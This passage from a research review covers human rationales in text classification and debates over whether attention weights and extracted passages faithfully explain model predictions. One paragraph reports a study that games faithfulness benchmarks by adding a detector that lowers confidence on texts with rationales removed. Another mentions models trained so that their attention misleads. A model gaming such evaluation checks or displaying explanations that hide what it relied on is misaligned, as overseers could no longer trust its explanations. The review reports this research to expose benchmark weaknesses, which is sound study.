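The 2007 film-review experiments narrowly favoured rationales on that question. Marking rationales for risk-of-bias judgements may take hardly any extra time, because a reviewer has to find the relevant sentence in a long article anyway. But the 2016 paper did not measure annotation time or test smaller training samples, which would have shown how quickly accuracy rises with more labels.

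Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison on cancer pathology reports in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* They had 128,649 reports from three American cancer registries and 99,125 rationales, and their classifiers had to identify at which of 69 body sites a cancer had started. They trained two versions of Clinical Longformer, a language model for long medical texts, on 87,252 reports, then added either 96,679 rationales or the same number of extra labelled reports.

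| Added to the training reports | Basic model: accuracy | Basic model: macro-F1 | Extended model: accuracy | Extended model: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |
| 96,679 rationales | 88.8% | 0.571 | 90.4% | 0.617 |
| 96,679 reports | 90.3% | 0.611 | 90.8% | 0.625 |

Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each cancer site and averages over the sites, so rare cancers count as much as common ones. Both models scored higher on both measures with extra reports than with rationales, though the confidence intervals overlap for the extended model. Metzner and colleagues advise teams to label more documents if they want accuracy.

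However, the comparison used equal numbers of items, not equal amounts of work. A rationale averaged 14 words and a training report 594. A specialist who has just read a report to check its diagnosis can probably highlight a phrase in seconds, but must read a new report from the start. Metzner and colleagues did not measure either time, but they agree with Zaidan and colleagues that marking the rationale while assigning the label gives the most benefit for the effort.

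The way the registries collected rationales may also have favoured the extra reports. Specialists marked passages only when they disagreed with the diagnosis that an automatic coding program had proposed. Nearly all the original training reports were therefore ones the program had miscoded, while most of the test reports were a random sample without rationales. If the extra reports also came from the general pool, as seems likely, adding them made the training data both larger and more like the test data.

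Metzner and colleagues also used the rationales differently from RA-CNN, which uses them to weight sentences. They gave their models each rationale as a separate short document with the same label as the report it came from. A model can learn from this that a phrase indicates colon cancer, for instance, but not where to look in a report that mentions several organs. In preliminary experiments, they had tried two methods closer to RA-CNN's, using the highlights as labels on individual words or as masks for attention, and both did worse than separate documents. This is evidence against the idea that the rationales would have helped if used as in RA-CNN, but it isn't conclusive, because neither method was RA-CNN's and the model was a different kind of network.

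The basic model reached 80.1% accuracy when trained on rationales alone and 88.1% when trained on reports with the rationales removed, almost the same as with full reports. Zaidan and colleagues had found the same ranking with film reviews. The rest of the text in the pathology reports evidently contained nearly all the information useful for classifying them, so rationales could add little.

Rationales might still be more worth collecting when labels are scarce. In *Ranking-Constrained Learning with Rationales for Text Classification*, Wang, Sharma and Bilgic (2022) trained neural networks on limited data with an added penalty based on rationales, and they report significant improvements on three collections. Metzner and colleagues got inconsistent results in what they call low-resource experiments, but in those experiments the rationales were scarce, not the labels. They added 100, 500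 or 1,000 rationales for each of ten common cancers to the full set of 87,252 labelled reports.

### When a model writes the reasons

Researchers can now also get reasons easily from language models. In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces training material for a smaller "student". The teacher can write out reasoning for each answer, and students trained on this reasoning as well as the answers tend to do better. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) investigated why in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. They call the reasoning a rationale, although it is new text rather than a passage marked in a document.

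Their teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, saw each question with its correct answer and wrote a justification. Three small students, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, then trained on versions of this material for three collections of multiple-choice questions about common sense and elementary science. GPT-2's accuracy shows the main results:

| What GPT-2 learned to write | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
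|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 67.2% | 69.7% | 66.3% |
| Shuffled reasoning, then answer | 34.6% | 41.6% | 32.9% |
| Answer, then reasoning | 70.9% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Answer, then shuffled reasoning | 69.6% | 70.2% | 70.6% |
| Answer, then up to 15 key words | 71.3% | 74.9% | 71.3% |

All three student models were most accurate when trained to give the answer before the reasoning. A student trained this way answers before it writes any reasoning, so the reasoning can't help it work out the answer to a new question. The reasoning must help by changing what the student learns during training, as a contrast example does for an SVM. Shuffling the words of the reasoning hardly affected accuracy when they came after the answer, but greatly reduced it when they came first, because the student then had to produce jumbled text before answering.

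Wadhwa and colleagues picked the key words with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a model's output. The choice of words mattered, since using 15 words that merely tend to occur in similar contexts to the answer gave little or no improvement.

They also paid people to choose up to 15 important words from the reasoning for about 2,000 QuaRel questions. Trained with these words, GPT-2 reached 67.1% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for answers alone and 71.3% for words chosen by gradients. The order was the same for the other two student models. People chose only 59% of the words that the gradient method chose. Judging by the overlap figures, they also chose somewhat fewer words overall, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy. Wadhwa and colleagues caution that people might have chosen other words with different instructions or a different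 interface.

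## Whether the passages a model shows are the ones it relied on

In 2016 Zhang, Marshall and Wallace offered RA-CNN's highest-weighted sentences as explanations of its classifications. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Wallace, both at Northeastern, argued against reading attention weights this way. They list several papers that had claimed interpretability for attention. They add in a footnote that they don't mean to single any of them out, since "one of the authors has himself presented (supervised) attention as providing interpretability", and they cite the RA-CNN paper. So Wallace knew that the new study bore on his own earlier claim. It is unclear from the footnote whether that claim led him to the question.

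The dispute that followed is about two properties of explanations. An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model relied on, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose a film-review classifier has learned that a certain actor appears mostly in good films. If it calls a review positive because of the actor's name but displays a sentence praising the script, the explanation is plausible but not faithful. Few readers would accept the actor's name as a reason, but displaying it would be faithful, and someone deciding whether to trust the classifier needs to see it.

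### Tests of attention weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and moving the weight to different words should change the prediction. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks that read a text in both directions.

One of their measures was the gradient, which is how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly while the attention weights stay fixed. Another was leave-one-out, which is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On a large collection of film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 for the recurrent network and about 0.65 for a simpler network that encodes each word separately and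 takes a weighted average. The two rankings therefore agreed on roughly two-thirds of word pairs for the recurrent network and more than four-fifths for the simpler one, while random rankings would agree on about half.

Jain and Wallace suspect that attention agrees weakly with gradients and leave-one-out because of the recurrent encoder. The encoder's vector for a word may describe the whole text, but a heatmap assigns that vector's weight to the word alone. Jain and Wallace concede that τ also counts the order of many irrelevant words, which adds noise. But this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was generally higher than attention's agreement with either.

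For the second property, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the network had put a large weight on "waste". They found weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes. When the network found diabetes, moving its attention to other words did change the answer, probably because a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis.

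Jain and Wallace did not test RA-CNN. They ran convolutional networks with ordinary attention over words, but put those results in an online supplement and wrote only that such networks "may enjoy similar properties" to the averaging network. Because RA-CNN encodes each sentence separately, its weights would probably match leave-one-out results better than a recurrent network's do, but they would still not include the scores of the sentence vectors.

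The search for alternative weights is harder to interpret. In the invented document from the earlier RA-CNN example, sentences A and B had weights of 0.9 and 0.3 and together added 0.63 to the score. Weights of 0.15 and 0.40 would also add 0.63, but B would then have the larger weight. Such alternatives exist for nearly any long document because the network reduces dozens or hundreds of weighted values to one number, so finding them doesn't show that the original weights were uninformative.

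### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made the same objection. The average film review in the collection has 179 words, so a two-class network has to combine 179 values into one, and many sets of weights can give the same result. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, although the network had learned to compute them together with the rest of the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing.

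They thought a fairer adversary would be a single trained network that imitates the original's predictions on every text while attending to different words, and they managed to train such networks. On the film reviews, one reached an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the ordinary network. Its attention weights were clearly different, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found by treating each text separately.

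They then gave various sets of weights to a simple network that reads each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the ordinary recurrent network's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an adversary's weights. The ordinary weights evidently pick out useful words, but this doesn't show that the recurrent network relied on those words, since a network may not use every informative word.

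Fixing all the attention weights to be equal lowered the recurrent network's F1 by less than one point on two collections of news texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter set those collections aside, because attention that makes no difference to performance can't explain much. They conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations, and that their adversarial models should make anyone who wants faithful ones cautious. In AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they advise researchers to test each task and setting separately.

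### Contrast examples as a test

Wallace's group next tried to measure the two properties separately. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven collections of texts with human rationales, including the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated. They measure plausibility by how well a model's chosen words match the human marks. For faithfulness they delete text and watch the model's confidence. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for text x, and r is the passage it offers as its rationale, then

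comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.40 without the rationale and 0.85 with the rationale alone, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

The text without the rationale r is a contrast example, a term and idea that DeYoung and colleagues take from Zaidan and colleagues' 2007 paper. Zaidan and colleagues trained a classifier using texts from which they had deleted the passages a person marked. DeYoung and colleagues instead test a trained model by deleting the passages it marked, to see whether it used the evidence it displays.

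On the film reviews, they compared several ways of ranking words by importance for the same model, a recurrent network on top of BERT. One of these, LIME, repeatedly alters a text, records the model's predictions and fits a simple model to them. The agreement score is 1 if a method ranks all the words people marked above the rest. The other two columns average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

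| Ranking method | Agreement with human rationales | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention matched human marks best but had the lowest comprehensiveness apart from random ranking. LIME's choices matched human marks barely better than chance, but deleting them reduced the model's confidence most. LIME has an advantage on the deletion measures because it finds important words by a similar procedure. On sufficiency, attention and LIME were almost level.

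DeYoung and colleagues call the measurement of faithfulness an open question, and their own measures turned out to be easy to game. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, added a detector to a model that recognises whether a text is whole, consists only of a rationale, or has had its rationale removed. Whole texts go to the original model as usual. If the rationale is missing, the system reports almost no confidence in the predicted class. On the film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the model's F1 of 92.4 or, on whole texts, its explanations. Even randomly chosen words went from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the trick. (The model and the number of deleted words differ from those behind the table.)

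An honest developer wouldn't build such a detector, so the result does not overturn the comparison between attention and LIME. But it exposes a weakness that also affects models built in good faith. A text with words deleted looks unlike anything in the training data, so a network's confidence may drop because the text is strange rather than because the deleted words mattered. Zaidan and colleagues' linear SVM had less of this problem, because any drop in its score after a deletion comes from the deleted words alone.

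### A classifier that sees only the extract

Another approach is to build the classifier so that nobody has to estimate which passage it used. Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace, who came from both sides of the attention dispute, did this together in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). Their method, FRESH, first trains a BERT model on whole texts, but uses it only to score the words, by attention or gradients. An extractor then keeps a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken stretch. Finally, a separate classifier learns from the extracts alone and receives only an extract when it classifies a new text.

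The word scores don't have to be faithful, because the classifier receives only the text that the extractor picks. With RA-CNN, there is no guarantee that the prediction rests only on the displayed sentences, because it also depends on sentences that aren't shown.

The loss in accuracy varied. With 30% of each film review, the best version reached an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a model that read everything. With 20% of each text in a collection of single sentences from film reviews, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.81. The guarantee is also less informative when the extract is longer. The full film reviews average 728 words, so a 30% extract is about 220 words, and a reader learns only that the evidence is somewhere in them.

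Jain and colleagues also tried training FRESH's extractor partly on human rationales, supplying them for 0%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the training texts. Classification improved slightly on Evidence Inference, where the model reads abstracts of clinical trials and decides how a treatment affected an outcome. It did not improve on MultiRC, which consists of questions about short passages. An older system by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, which trains its extractor and classifier together, gained considerably more from human rationales on Evidence Inference but nothing on MultiRC. FRESH gets its initial word scores from a model trained on labels, so human rationales may add less to it.

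The researchers tested whether the extracts made sense to people by asking paid volunteers to classify 100 texts from each of two collections after reading only an extract.

| Extract shown | Film reviews: correct | MultiRC: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | 99% | 87% |
| FRESH, unbroken stretch | 92% | 69% |
| Random, unbroken stretch | 84% | 65% |

FRESH's extracts were exactly the text its classifier had used, but on MultiRC they helped people little more than random extracts did, so a faithful explanation is not necessarily useful to a reader.

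Jain and colleagues concede that their method cannot readily show why the extractor chose a passage or how the classifier used it. The first limit matters because the scoring model processes the whole text. Suppose it classifies a review as positive because of an actor's name but gives its highest scores to a few words of praise. The classifier then receives those words and labels the review positive. The extract faithfully explains the classifier's step but omits the actor's name, which influenced the choice of extract.

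### What human rationales do for explanations

Zhang and colleagues had not tested whether RA-CNN's sentences made good explanations. Strout and colleagues tested this on film reviews by comparing RA-CNN with AT-CNN, which learns its sentence weights without human marks. They used 166 test reviews that both networks had classified correctly. Paid judges saw two copies of each review, each with one network's top three sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the classification. They preferred RA-CNN's sentences for 43% of the reviews and AT-CNN's for 20%, and found the two equal for 36%. Judges also preferred AT-CNN's sentences to random ones, by 57% to 16%. In the published examples, AT-CNN's sentences tend to be about the plot, while RA-CNN's give opinions such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking".

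This is good evidence that training on human rationales makes explanations more plausible, but not that it makes them more faithful, because the judges could not know which sentences had affected either network's score.

Strout and colleagues also looked at reviews that both networks had misclassified. RA-CNN's sentences tended to support the wrong answer, while AT-CNN's more often supported the right one. The researchers consider the sample too small to be conclusive, and judging by the accuracy figures, it was only about nine reviews. If the pattern is real, RA-CNN's explanations would make its mistakes harder to spot. They might also be more faithful, since a network that gets a review wrong has presumably relied on something that supports the wrong answer.

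Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested human rationales as if they were a model's own explanations. They recorded the model's confidence after deleting the marked words, to measure comprehensiveness, and after keeping only those words, to measure sufficiency. Across six collections, including the film reviews, they found that human rationales do not necessarily score well. For RoBERTa, the most accurate of their four models, comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On five of the six collections, human rationales also scored lower on sufficiency for RoBERTa than for simpler models such as logistic regression.

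A low score can mean that the annotator missed some evidence, or that the model uses evidence no person would mark. The measure does not distinguish these cases, and a model's bias towards one answer can distort it further. One classifier of online comments was so biased towards "no personal attack" that even an empty rationale scored as fully sufficient for that answer. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each score with the model's output for an empty text. They conclude that human rationales should not simply serve as the gold standard for explanations. A model that has learned to use the actor's name ought to score badly on a human rationale, because the annotator marked something else.

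Training might bring the passages a model shows closer to the ones it relies on. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) describes methods that penalise a classifier when a map of its important words departs from a human rationale. These methods aim to make the classifier rely on more plausible words, but the penalty applies to the map, which can improve without changing what the classifier relies on. DeYoung and colleagues cite work by Pruthi and others showing that it is easy to train models whose attention weights mislead. A model trained to display human-like reasons therefore needs a test of faithfulness as much as any other model does.

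Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, applied such a penalty to attention weights, much as Zhang and colleagues had suggested for future work in 2016. They trained four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters on 14 tasks from six collections. Average performance rose in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, but the gain was consistent across training runs in only 10 of those. The largest benefit they highlight was in recognising arguments on topics absent from the training data, where BERT's F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

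Kamp and colleagues found that sufficiency, the degree to which the marked words alone are enough for a confident prediction, did not predict where rationales would help most, as they had expected it to. For BERT, the correlation across the six collections was in the expected direction but far from significant (−0.49, p = 0.33). In individual texts, any relation was the opposite of the one expected, with BERT and GPT-Neo more often right when removing the unmarked words lowered their confidence. The researchers conclude that sufficiency measures the influence of the unmarked text rather than the value of the marked words. A team still has to collect some rationales and train with them to find out whether they will improve a classifier.
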